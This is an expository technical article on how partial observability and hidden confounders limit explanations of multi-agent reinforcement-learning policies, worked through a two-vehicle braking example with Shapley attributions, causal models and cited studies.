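# How Partial Observability and Hidden Confounders Limit Explanations of Multi-Agent Policies

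## What do agents, records and explanations each leave unseen?

A policy is the rule an agent uses to turn its observations into an action, or into a probability for each action. In a multi-agent system, several agents follow their policies at the same time in a shared environment, as cars do at a junction or robots do in a warehouse. Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of research that tries to show people who build or investigate these systems why an agent acted as it did. Its methods produce scores for the agent's inputs, simplified copies of its policy, and accounts of what would have happened if something had been different.

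Partial observability and hidden confounders limit all of these. Partial observability means that an agent, or the person explaining it, sees only part of the state of the world. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a dialogue agent, which observes what a user writes but not what the user wants. A hidden confounder is an unrecorded factor that influences two recorded variables, so that they move together although neither causes the other. The two conditions cause different problems, although they often occur in the same system and are easy to treat as one. A toy case with exact numbers is enough to show the difference.

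### Two vehicles and an unlogged hazard

Two vehicles approach the same stretch of road. Half the time there is a hazard on it, and no log records whether there was. Each vehicle has a private sensor that is right 90% of the time, whether or not there is a hazard. The sensors err independently given the state of the road. Each vehicle brakes if its own sensor reports a hazard and otherwise drives on. The vehicles do not communicate or react to each other.

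When a hazard is present, both sensors report it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. When the road is clear, both report a hazard only if both are wrong, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Each road condition has probability 0.5, so the probability that both sensors report a hazard is 0.405 + 0.005 = 0.41. The remaining cells work the same way.

| | Both report a hazard | Only vehicle 1 | Only vehicle 2 | Neither |
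|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard present | 0.405 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| Road clear | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.405 |
| Total | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

Vehicle 1 therefore brakes in half of all approaches (0.41 + 0.09). Vehicle 2 also brakes in 0.41 / 0.50 = 82% of those approaches, but in only 18% of the approaches where vehicle 1 drives on. Vehicle 2 does not respond to vehicle 1, but someone with only the brake records would see this difference of 64 percentage points and might reasonably conclude that it does.

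### What an agent acts on

The usual model for this kind of situation is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, in which several agents act on separate, incomplete observations of one state. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) lists its parts. In the vehicle example, the state is whether the hazard is present, and the joint action is a pair of choices, each to brake or drive on. An observation function gives the probability of each pair of readings in each state, such as 0.81 for two positive readings when the hazard is present. A transition function gives the probability of each next state after a joint action. The remaining parts are an initial distribution over states (here fifty-fifty) and a time horizon (here one step). Definitions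 differ slightly on rewards. *Causal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Grimbly, Shock and Pretorius, 2021) includes a reward function and a discount factor, while Triantafyllou and colleagues include each agent's reward in its observations.

Each agent in this model acts on its information state rather than on the state itself. The information state is everything the agent's policy uses at that moment, including its memory of past observations. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents the simplest version, in which that memory is the full list of the agent's own past actions and observations. Practical agents compress this list, so *Agent policies from higher-order causal functions* (2025) counts the rule that updates the memory as part of the policy, along with the rule that picks the action.

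This matters when someone tries to explain a single decision. In the example, the information state is just the current reading. Suppose instead that vehicle 1 took two readings on the way in and braked if either was positive. It would then sometimes brake when the latest reading was clear, and an explainer who had only that reading could not tell why. The policy would be consistent, but the explainer would be missing half of the policy's input.

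Given the information states, each agent picks its action separately, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities. This product rule holds only when the information states are given. The brake log lacks the readings, and in it both vehicles brake in 41% of approaches, compared with the 25% expected from two independent fifty-fifty choices. Agents that decide separately can still act in step because their information comes from the same world.

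### Seeing, doing and imagining

To say exactly what is wrong with "vehicle 2 takes its cue from vehicle 1", one needs a model of causes as well as probabilities. A structural causal model supplies it. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, define it by four ingredients: background variables from outside the model, variables inside the model, a function that computes each inside variable from its causes and some background variables, and a probability distribution over the background variables. For the two vehicles, write H for the hazard, O₁ and O₂ for the readings, and A₁ and A₂ for braking, each equal to 1 or 0:

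- H = U, where U is 1 half the time
- O₁ = H, unless sensor 1 errs, in which case O₁ = 1 − H; the same for O₂ and sensor 2
- A₁ = O₁ and A₂ = O₂

The sensor errors are also background variables, each with probability 0.1. Triantafyllou and colleagues show that any Dec-POMDP with a fixed joint policy can be rewritten in the same way, as a structural causal model in which each state, observation, information state and action has an equation and a noise term.

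An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. Computing do(A₁ = 1) means replacing the equation A₁ = O₁ with A₁ = 1 and leaving every other equation unchanged. Vehicle 2's equation does not contain A₁, so making vehicle 1 brake leaves the probability that vehicle 2 brakes at 0.5. That probability is 0.82 when one only observes vehicle 1 braking.

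The source of the difference is visible in a pair of formulas that da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give for actions and rewards. Both quantities average over the hidden factor, and only the weights differ. Applied to the vehicles:

- Seeing: 0.9 × P(hazard | A₁ = 1) + 0.1 × P(clear | A₁ = 1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82
- Doing: 0.9 × P(hazard) + 0.1 × P(clear) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5

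Vehicle 1's braking is evidence of a hazard when its own policy causes it, but not when an experimenter presses the pedal.

A counterfactual describes what would have happened in a particular episode if something had been different. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that a Dec-POMDP alone cannot determine this, because it gives the probabilities of next states after another action, not the state that would have followed in that episode. A structural causal model can, in three steps that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls abduction, action and prediction. Abduction infers the background variables from what happened, action changes the equation in question, and prediction recomputes the outcome with the same background variables.

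If both vehicles braked in an episode, would vehicle 2 have braked on a clear road? Either there was a hazard and both sensors worked (probability 0.405), or the road was clear and both sensors erred (0.005). Vehicle 2 would still brake on a clear road only in the second case, so the probability is 0.005 / 0.41, or about 1.2%. The intervention do(H = 0) gives 10%, the sensor's ordinary false alarm rate. The counterfactual probability is lower because both vehicles braking makes it very likely that the sensors were working in that episode. It also depends on the exact form of the equations, and other equations with the same probabilities can give a different figure.

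Bareinboim and colleagues arrange the three kinds of question in a hierarchy of seeing, doing and imagining. Questions about seeing can be answered directly from a log of observations, but answering questions about doing or imagining from the same log requires assumptions.

### When a missing variable misleads, and when it only leaves a hole

*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) defines a confounder as an unobserved common cause. That is close to what most people mean, but the definition also needs to specify what the confounder is a common cause of. *On the definition of a confounder* (VanderWeele and Shpitser, 2013) ties the word to the effect of one particular exposure on one particular outcome. It also rejects the traditional test, under which any earlier variable associated with both the exposure and the outcome is a confounder, because adjusting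 for some such variables creates bias where there was none. It instead defines a confounder as a member of some minimal set of variables that, when adjusted for together, removes the confounding.

So the hazard confounds the effect of vehicle 1's braking on vehicle 2's, but not the effect of vehicle 1's reading on its own braking. The hazard influences vehicle 1's braking only through that reading.

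A hidden confounder can make an influence appear where there is none, as with the vehicles, and it can also reverse the apparent direction of a real one. In Bareinboim and colleagues' hypothetical clinic, physicians give one treatment to the oldest fifth of patients and another to everybody else, and the records omit age. With the free parameter in their equations set to 0.2, giving everyone the first treatment would cure 40% and giving everyone the second would cure 20%. The records show recovery rates of 0% for the first treatment and 25% for the second, because the oldest patients do not recover under either.

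Many missing variables don't distort the effects estimated from a log. In a variant of the example, vehicle 2 also brakes whenever its wheels detect a wet road, which happens in one approach in five, independently of everything else. The log contains vehicle 2's readings and its braking but not the wet road. Vehicle 2 always brakes after a positive reading and brakes 20% of the time after a clear one. An experimenter who forced the readings would get the same two numbers, so the log correctly shows that a positive reading raises the chance of braking by 80 percentage points. But an explanation built on the log is incomplete, because it can't account for the braking that follows a clear reading.

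If spray on a wet road trips the hazard sensor, so that it always reports a hazard there, the wet road becomes a common cause of the reading and the braking. In the log, clear readings then occur only on dry roads and vehicle 2 never brakes after one, so a hazard reading appears to raise the braking rate by the full 100 percentage points. If the reading were forced to clear, the vehicle would still brake in one approach out of five, so the true effect is 80 points, as before. The explanation is confounded because it attributes some of the wet road's effect to the sensor. This is hard to notice because the confounded log looks better than the incomplete one, with no unexplained cases to raise suspicion.

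Research on single agents draws the same contrast. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues note that in an ordinary partially observable process, a hidden state leaves the observed and interventional probabilities equal, and they differ only when a hidden factor also influences the actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the first situation as a modelling problem, which the agent can plan around by tracking its beliefs, and the second as an identification problem, in which standard estimates are biased without any warning. The survey adds that one variable can have several roles. For example, the severity of a patient's illness may be partly observed by the physician and, in the hospital's data, be a confounder of treatment and prognosis.

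### Hidden from whom?

The physician knows things that are missing from the hospital's data. More generally, Bareinboim and colleagues stress that which variables count as observed depends on the observer. Schulte and Poupart give the example of an athlete deciding whether to shoot, with an injury that affects both the decision and the chance of scoring. The injury confounds what a coach learns by watching, but not what the athlete learns from experience, because the athlete knows about it. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) formalizes this distinction by splitting the hidden factor into a part that the acting expert sees but that may be missing from the log, and a part that the expert does not see either.

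In the vehicle example, neither vehicle observes the hazard itself or the other's reading, so a vehicle with a positive reading can be at most 90% confident that there is something on the road. An explainer with the brake log observes neither the hazard nor either reading. This gap is separate from the vehicles' gap and has a separate remedy. If the explainer is given both readings, it can account for every action, although the hazard remains hidden from everyone.

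Giving the explainer the hazard instead, as a simulator easily could, makes the result worse. Access to the state of the world can't replace access to the information state. The explainer then has more information about the road than either vehicle, but one action in ten looks senseless, such as a vehicle braking for nothing or driving straight at an obstacle.

Recording the readings also helps with the common cause. Schulte and Poupart prove that once an observer accounts for all the direct causes of an action, observing the action and forcing it lead to the same predictions. The only direct cause of vehicle 1's braking is its reading. Among approaches with a positive reading, vehicle 2 brakes 82% of the time whether vehicle 1 brakes by itself or an experimenter makes it brake, so vehicle 1's apparent influence should vanish. But the log can't show this, because vehicle 1 always obeys its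 sensor and the log therefore contains no approach in which it had a positive reading and drove on. Ghosh (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, faces the same problem with expert agents that never deviate, and deals with it by mixing random actions into their policies during data collection, which an investigator limited to existing logs cannot do.

### Attributions and the Shapley value

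Many explanations take the form of an attribution, a score for how much an input, an action or an agent contributed to a decision or an outcome. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey the methods that divide a single prediction among its input features. The best-studied of them is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. Let N be a set of d contributors and let v(S) be the amount that a subset S achieves without the rest, with v equal to zero for the empty set. Contributor i receives

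φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ), summed over all subsets S of N that do not contain i.

The last bracket is what i adds when it joins S. The weight in front is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i if the contributors arrive in random order. The Shapley value is the average of what i adds over all orders of arrival. It is the only rule that divides the whole total among the contributors, gives equal shares to interchangeable contributors, gives nothing to a contributor that never adds anything, and makes each contributor's share in the sum of two games equal to the sum of its shares in each.

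Suppose the outcome is worth 1 if both vehicles brake and 0 otherwise. If vehicle 1 is added first, it contributes 0 and vehicle 2 contributes 1. The reverse order swaps these contributions, so averaging over both orders gives each vehicle half the credit. This calculation starts with both vehicles driving on. If vehicle 1 is already braking at the start, vehicle 2 gets all the credit. Sarpong and Commey work through the same arithmetic for a product of two inputs and conclude that both results are valid because they answer different comparison questions.

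The Shapley value is therefore unique only for a given value function v, which somebody has to choose. For a policy's inputs, that includes choosing what it means for an input to be absent, and the conditional and interventional definitions give different results whenever inputs are correlated. Sarpong and Commey also warn against reading attributions as causal effects, which is valid only under assumptions about how the data arose that authors rarely state.

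### Four things one might want explained

"Why did vehicle 1 brake?" can be a question about how the policy turns readings into actions. The policy brakes on a positive reading and not on a clear one, whether or not the hazard is present. An explainer who has the policy and its whole information state can therefore answer in full. The risk is the explainer's gap, where the explainer lacks part of the information state, such as an earlier reading.

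The question of why vehicle 1 brakes can also be about the road. "Because there was a hazard" is the right answer in 90% of the cases in which it brakes, and in the other 10% the sensor gave a false alarm. A gap between the world and what the agent observes can make this explanation wrong, because the world affects the agent's action only through those observations.

Somebody studying the pair may want to know whether one agent influences the other. The common cause is the main threat to answering that question, as the 0.82 and the 0.5 show. In Ghosh's example from real traffic, a model of an autonomous vehicle may learn to accelerate because the car in the next lane moves, when the green light is the reason both cars move.

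Responsibility for an outcome is the most vulnerable of the four, because any of the three gaps can undermine it. Suppose vehicle 2 follows vehicle 1 so closely that they collide whenever vehicle 1 brakes and vehicle 2 does not, which happens in 9% of approaches. Under the simplest test of causation, which Triantafyllou and colleagues take as their starting point, an action is a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it. Both vehicles' actions pass this test, because the collision would not have happened if vehicle 1 had driven on or if vehicle 2 had braked. An investigator would next ask whose sensor was wrong. Either there was a hazard and vehicle 2's sensor missed it, or the road was clear and vehicle 1's sensor raised a false alarm. The table gives each case a probability of 0.045, so the odds given the brake log are exactly one to one, and a longer log of the same kind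 would not change them.

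## Can a feature attribution be wrong about an agent whose network is fully known?

Suppose a radio link now delivers vehicle 2's reading to vehicle 1, giving vehicle 1's network two inputs. The network still brakes exactly when vehicle 1's own reading is positive, regardless of vehicle 2's reading. An investigator has the network, its weights and the contents of its memory. This access seems to leave little room for error, and it rules out error on one question.

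That question is how the network responds to its inputs. The investigator can feed in all four combinations of readings, and the network will brake on the two in which its own reading is positive. The hazard makes the readings agree on the road, but it doesn't affect values the investigator enters in a bench test. The investigator is intervening on every direct cause of the action at once, so no hidden confounder can distort the result.

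The investigator has to set the memory as well as the readings. With the two-reading policy, an investigator who varies only the current reading will find that it either fully determines the action or has no effect on it, depending on what the last run left in memory.

An attribution condenses these measurements into one score per input. To do that, it needs the output the network would give if some of the inputs were absent, and this step brings the hidden hazard back into the calculation. A standard calculation can give the ignored reading about a third of the credit for braking.

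### Two ways to leave out a reading

A network has no output for a missing input. *ReShap* (2026) makes this point about reinforcement learning policies, meaning policies that an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, and warns that blanking out features can produce states unlike any the policy normally meets. The usual solution is to average the output over values that the missing input might have had. Conditional Shapley values use the values that tend to accompany the inputs that are present. Interventional Shapley values use the missing input's ordinary distribution, whatever the other inputs are. (Some papers call conditional values "observational" and interventional values "marginal".)

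Take an approach in which both readings are positive, so the vehicle brakes. The value function, which the Shapley formula needs for every set of known inputs, is the average probability of braking:

| Known readings | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Vehicle 1's own | 1 | 1 |
| Vehicle 2's | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ in one cell. When vehicle 2's reading is positive, vehicle 1's is positive too in 82% of approaches, and the conditional calculation takes this into account. The interventional calculation leaves vehicle 1's reading at fifty-fifty. Averaging what each reading adds over the two possible orders gives:

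- Conditional, own reading: ½ × (1 − 0.50) + ½ × (1 − 0.82) = 0.34
- Conditional, unused reading: ½ × (0.82 − 0.50) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.16
- Interventional, own reading: ½ × (1 − 0.50) + ½ × (1 − 0.50) = 0.50
- Interventional, unused reading: ½ × (0.50 − 0.50) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0

Each pair adds up to 0.50, the gap between certain braking and the average rate of braking.

The unused reading gets its conditional value of 0.16 entirely because of the hazard. With the same network, that value would be 0 if the sensors were unrelated and 0.25 if they always agreed.

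### Is the unused reading's credit a mistake?

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that an attribution is wrong if it credits an input that has no effect on the output, which can happen when two inputs always agree. The paper distinguishes a feature of the world from the number the algorithm receives as input. The two normally match, but an experimenter can change the number without changing the world. The other inputs then keep their usual distribution, as the interventional calculation assumes. This calculation requires knowing only that the inputs cause the output, so it can be used even if the features have a hidden common cause.

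They were criticizing the theory behind SHAP, a widely used software package for Shapley attributions. SHAP's creators had defined the values conditionally, then approximated them with the interventional formula because it was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues thought the approximation was right and the definition wrong, and wanted to stop other researchers from trying to improve the software by making it follow the definition more closely.

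They also ran numerical tests, which add less than the argument does. On linear models, they compared both kinds of value with a known correct answer, the input's coefficient times its distance from its mean, and the interventional values came much closer. But for a linear model that product is also the exact formula for the interventional value, so the result should not persuade anyone who doubts that the product is the right target.

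The main objection to interventional values is that they depend on how the network behaves on inputs that never occur. If the two sensors always agreed, a network that copied its own vehicle's reading and one that copied the other vehicle's would behave identically on every road. In each network, the interventional value would be 0.50 for the copied reading and 0 for the other. This difference between the networks would come entirely from cases where the readings disagree. Training would not have included such cases, so the networks' behaviour on them may be arbitrary. The conditional values would be 0.25 for each reading in both networks.

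In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) generated 10,000 data points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden binary variable, as if 20 sensors were observing one hazard. In the other 1%, the first five features followed the opposite value. A model learned to identify these outliers without error, and a correct explanation should have given the five deviant features the highest scores. Interventional explanations did not do this in a quarter of cases when the noise was lowest and in two thirds when it was highest, because they combined features from different data points and so created artificial outliers that the model reacted to. Conditional explanations had a far lower error rate, but the test favoured them because Frye and colleagues knew the exact distribution of the data. Outside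 such experiments, anyone using conditional explanations has to estimate that distribution and may get it wrong.

In the same study, Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then retrained it with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The new network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of people, because other features reveal much of the same information. Its interventional value for sex was zero, but its conditional values were similar to the original network's. The zero is accurate about which input the network uses, but it would mislead an auditor looking for discrimination.

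*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek et al., 2020) argues that the right choice between interventional and conditional values depends on the purpose, and gives an example for each side. In the first, a model predicts whether loan applicants will default, and hypothetical applicants try to lower their predicted risk by changing their highest-ranked features to average values. Applicants who used the interventional ranking lowered their predicted risk much more, because changing a feature that the model ignores doesn't affect its prediction. The second example uses measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depends on 40 of them. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes, because the model had used only some genes from correlated groups and conditional values gave some credit to the ones it dropped.

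In the vehicle example, 0.50 and 0 are the better attributions for someone who wants to know which input the network uses. The values 0.34 and 0.16 measure how informative each reading is about the braking, which depends on both the network and the road. It is a mistake to read 0.16 as evidence that vehicle 1 responds to what vehicle 2 reports.

### Causal Shapley values and the graph they need

A third option is to intervene on the features in the world. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, set a feature to its value and let the effects spread to the other features before the network receives them. For the unused reading, this means forcing sensor 2 to report a hazard and checking whether sensor 1 becomes more likely to report one.

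The recorded readings aren't enough to answer this. Suppose there is no hazard, and sensor 1 simply repeats sensor 2's reading 82% of the time and reports the opposite otherwise. Both readings are then positive in 41% of approaches, both are clear in another 41%, and each of the two mixed cases makes up 9%. The hidden hazard produces exactly the same frequencies. But here, forcing sensor 2 to report a hazard would raise vehicle 1's braking rate to 82%, whereas with a hidden hazard it would stay at 50%.

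Heskes and colleagues compare four causal structures that all fit the same data, using a linear model that ignores one of its two features. Applied to the vehicles, their comparison looks like this:

| Assumed reason why the readings agree | Braking rate with sensor 2 forced positive | Own reading | Unused reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading 2 causes reading 1 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Reading 1 causes reading 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
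| A hidden hazard causes both | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Each influences the other | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.16 |

In every row, the conditional values are 0.34 and 0.16 and the interventional values are 0.50 and 0, so neither kind reflects the causal structure. Causal values reflect it only because the analyst has supplied that structure. An analyst who overlooks the hazard and draws an arrow from reading 2 to reading 1 will get 0.16 for reading 2 and may well present it as a causal finding.

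Heskes and colleagues also split each value into a direct effect, which a feature has on the output through its own input, and an indirect effect, which it has by changing other features. The 0.16 is entirely indirect. They argue for counting indirect effects with the example of a model that predicts bicycle rentals from the season and the temperature. If the model uses only the temperature, a winter day and an autumn day at 13°C have the same interventional values, even though 13°C is warm for winter and cool for autumn. Causal values can account for the season's effect on temperature.

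Even with an agreed graph, the attributions depend on which orders of the readings are used. If reading 2 causes reading 1, one can average over both orders, as above, or use only the order in which the cause comes first. The second method, called asymmetric, assigns 0.32 to the unused reading and 0.18 to vehicle 1's own reading. Heskes and colleagues say the choice depends on the context, and note that people often assign most of the credit or blame to the root cause of a chain of events.

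A real system might have both a hidden hazard and a link between the sensors. The readings alone would not show how much of their agreement came from each, so the data and the assumed graph would no longer determine the unused reading's causal value, which means it would not be identifiable. Hidden causes do not always prevent identification. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) covers how to estimate such values when there are hidden confounders, provided that the necessary causal quantities are identifiable. They are identifiable in the third row of the table because the graph rules out any influence of one reading on the other.

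*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) shows how to check this in advance. The calculation is impossible if the value of even one subset of features is unidentifiable. The paper proves that if any subset has an unidentifiable value, some individual feature does too. For a network with 20 inputs, 20 checks can replace more than a million. The check assumes the graph is correct, so it can't reveal a hidden cause that the analyst left out.

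### Attributions for agents that learn from rewards

Most of the work so far concerns models that make a single prediction. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) extends it to agents that make a series of decisions. It separates the agent's behaviour, the outcome of that behaviour, and a prediction of the outcome, which earlier attributions often mixed up.

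In one of their examples, a vehicle follows road signs that show a direction and a distance. It obeys the direction and ignores the distance. The first sign points right and gives 10 miles, and the next points left and gives 2 miles. At the first junction, both routes to the destination are equally long, so the direction affects the vehicle's behaviour but not its outcome, and the direction's score for the outcome is 0.

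To explain behaviour, Beechey and colleagues mainly use conditional values, averaged over the states that the policy visits. Direction and distance then get 0.25 each for the right turn, even though the vehicle ignores the distance. As with two sensors that always agree, either part of the sign is enough to predict what the vehicle will do on this route. Interventional values would be 0.50 for direction and 0 for distance, but calculating them involves working out what the vehicle would do at a "right, 2 miles" sign, and no such sign exists.

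They accept the shared credit because learned networks usually depend at least slightly on all their inputs, so an unused feature is rare outside constructed examples, and because a policy's response to an impossible state is hard to interpret. They also prove that, among all policies that use only the known features, the conditional average is the closest to the original in mean squared error. But they warn that the resulting scores do not reveal causal mechanisms or the agent's internal reasoning.

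Because conditional attributions average over visited states, one agent's attributions can change when another agent does. Suppose vehicle 2 gets a cheaper sensor that is right only 70% of the time. The two readings now agree in 66% of approaches (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3), and vehicle 1's conditional values change from 0.34 and 0.16 to 0.42 and 0.08, although vehicle 1 itself has not changed. In a team whose members observe each other's actions, retraining one agent can change the explanation of another in the same way. Comparing an agent's conditional attributions before and after an update therefore does not show whether that agent has changed.

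This research has mostly dealt with single agents. *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the feature attributions it builds on as work on single-agent reinforcement learning and other machine learning models. The framework of Beechey and colleagues also assumes that the agent observes the full state. Beechey and Şimşek (2025) keep this assumption in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, which makes the framework faster by training networks to estimate the averages and the Shapley values. For an agent with only a partial view, the features to score would be the parts of its information state, including its memory.

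### How much of the uncertainty comes from missing inputs?

Someone explaining an agent may also want to know why it is unsure. *EXPOSURE* (Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) attributes the uncertainty in an agent's return (the total reward it goes on to collect) to features. For any set of visible features, it splits the variance of the return into two parts. The observational part comes from the masked features and disappears when all features are visible, while the inherent part remains.

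In the vehicle example, suppose braking earns 1 if there is a hazard and 0 if the road is clear. Without the vehicle's reading, the expected reward for braking is 0.5, with a variance of 0.25. With the reading, the expected reward is 0.9 after a positive result and 0.1 after a negative one. The variance of these two expected rewards is 0.16, which is the observational part. The variance that remains after either reading is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which is the inherent part.

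EXPOSURE uses one network both to choose actions and to produce explanations. Farhadyar and colleagues trained it with random features masked, so it learned to infer what the hidden values might be. The more common approach is to train a second network to imitate the agent on masked inputs, so the explanations describe that network rather than the agent.

EXPOSURE was tested on tic-tac-toe and on Minesweeper with a 4 × 4 board and three mines. These games are small enough to calculate the exact Shapley values, and the score was the rank correlation between EXPOSURE's attributions and those values. A score of 1 means that both rank the features in the same order.

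For the observational part in tic-tac-toe, EXPOSURE reached a correlation of 0.64 against a random opponent and 0.42 against a nearly perfect one, compared with 0.53 and 0.23 for the better of two baselines. For the inherent part, the corresponding correlations for EXPOSURE were 0.69 and 0.85. In Minesweeper, it reached 0.82 for the inherent part, compared with 0.68 for the better baseline. It won 75.5% of its Minesweeper games, compared with 49.5% for a baseline, while its tic-tac-toe results were about as good as the baselines'. A correlation of 0.42 still leaves many features out of order, and Farhadyar and colleagues note that a correct order would not show that the sizes of the estimates are right.

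EXPOSURE studies single agents, and the experimenters know every feature they mask. They can compare the agent's estimates with the exact values because they have the complete board observation. Nobody can make this comparison for a factor that is missing from the agent's inputs.

Such a factor ends up in the inherent part. The 0.09 in the vehicle example exists only because the vehicle can't observe the hazard directly, and it would fall to zero if the state of the road became an input. The same is true of Minesweeper, where the only source of randomness is the position of the mines. "Inherent" therefore means inherent given the current inputs, so a large inherent part does not show that better sensors would be useless.

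### Confounders, suppressors and bright pixels

A more practical use of attributions is to check whether a network has learned to rely on something it shouldn't. An input can carry information about the right answer only because a hidden cause affects both. It can also be a suppressor, which carries no information about the answer by itself but helps the network correct another input.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a blood glucose test for diabetes in patients who have eaten breakfast. Diabetes and carbohydrates both raise glucose, so a good predictor adjusts for breakfast. The conditional Shapley value of carbohydrates is therefore negative, as if a large breakfast protected against diabetes. But breakfast and diabetes are independent in this example, and a large breakfast is only another explanation for a high reading.

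Their remedy is to treat the other features as if someone had set them, while still observing the feature under study. Breakfast then gets a score of zero. But the method needs a known causal graph and assumes no hidden confounders, so it can't be used in the vehicles' situation.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether common attribution methods respond to either role. They trained image classifiers on three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs. In the confounded version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the balanced version, it appeared on half of each, so it was uninformative but could act as a suppressor. The third version had no watermarks. They ran five attribution methods on test images with and without the watermark.

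The confounded and balanced classifiers had learned different things. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the confounded classifiers scored 0.92 on confounded test images but only 0.79 on balanced ones. The balanced classifiers scored about 0.89 on both.

The attributions barely reflected this. When the watermark was present, its area received about twice the average importance, whichever version the classifier had been trained on. Depending on the method, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance, while training on the confounded or the balanced version explained only 2% to 3%. The area received even more importance when the classifier had been trained without any watermarks. A simple edge detection filter, which has no access to the classifier, produced similar pictures.

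Clark and colleagues conclude that the attributions mostly followed visual salience. They also reversed the colour encoding, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels, and retrained the classifiers. The pictures contained the same information and the classifiers performed equally well, but for three of the five methods the watermark now lowered the importance of its area. For one of those three, this happened only if the training images had included watermarks. One likely reason is again how the methods treat absence. Many gradient-based methods compare an image with an all-zero reference, as Sarpong and Commey point out, and that reference is black under one encoding and white under the other.

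The experiment used one type of network, default settings and photographs, so it does not show that exact Shapley values for an agent with two readings would fail in the same way. It is more relevant to agents that act on camera images or game screens. Clark and colleagues note that important objects in Atari games often stand out from a plain background, so an attribution map that highlights them may look right even if it reveals little about the policy. In their own study, the drop from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative revealed that the classifiers relied on it.

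## What goes wrong when explanations are learned from recorded behaviour?

Clark and colleagues ran their classifiers on new images and found that the classifiers relied on the watermark. Someone who has only a log of agents' behaviour can't test the agents in new situations. An accident investigator may be in this position, as may anyone who studies another company's vehicles from the roadside. They have no control over the situations the agents meet or the actions the agents take.

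### An influence of 64 points that isn't there

In the original two-vehicle example, without the radio link, a log that records only whether each vehicle braked shows vehicle 2 braking 64 percentage points more often when vehicle 1 brakes. But forcing vehicle 1 to brake would not change how often vehicle 2 brakes. A longer log would only make the estimate of the 64-point difference more precise, so the wrong conclusion, that vehicle 1's braking affects vehicle 2's, would look more certain.

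Recording the hazard removes the gap:

| | Vehicle 2 brakes when vehicle 1 brakes | Vehicle 2 brakes when vehicle 1 drives on | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard not recorded | 0.41 / 0.50 = 0.82 | 0.09 / 0.50 = 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Hazard present | 0.405 / 0.45 = 0.90 | 0.045 / 0.05 = 0.90 | 0 |
| Road clear | 0.005 / 0.05 = 0.10 | 0.045 / 0.45 = 0.10 | 0 |

The first row mixes the other two in different proportions, because a hazard is present in 90% of approaches where vehicle 1 brakes but only 10% of those where it drives on.

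Controlling for an imperfect record of the hazard removes only part of the error. Suppose a roadside camera is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent of the sensors' errors. When the camera reports a hazard, vehicle 2 brakes 89% of the time if vehicle 1 brakes and 50% of the time if it doesn't. When the camera reports a clear road, the figures are 50% and 11%. An investigator who controls for the camera's reports still finds a gap of 39 points, even though vehicle 1's braking has no effect on vehicle 2's.

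### Measuring influence when the policies are available

With access to the policies, one can calculate how one agent would have responded if another had acted differently. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) used this calculation in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* to train agents rather than explain them. They gave each agent an extra reward for influencing others, hoping the agents would learn to coordinate.

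To measure agent k's influence on agent j, they take j's action probabilities given what k did. They then average j's action probabilities over everything k might have done instead, and compare the two:

influence = D_KL[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ, uⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ, uⱼ) ]

Here sⱼ is j's current observation and uⱼ is j's memory. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only if they are the same. Averaged over many steps, the score estimates the mutual information between the two actions, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other when sⱼ and uⱼ are already known.

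Vehicle 2's reading determines its action regardless of what vehicle 1 does, so this measure correctly gives an influence of zero. If we don't condition on the reading, the mutual information computed from the brake log is 0.32 bits, out of a maximum of 1 bit for a choice between two actions.

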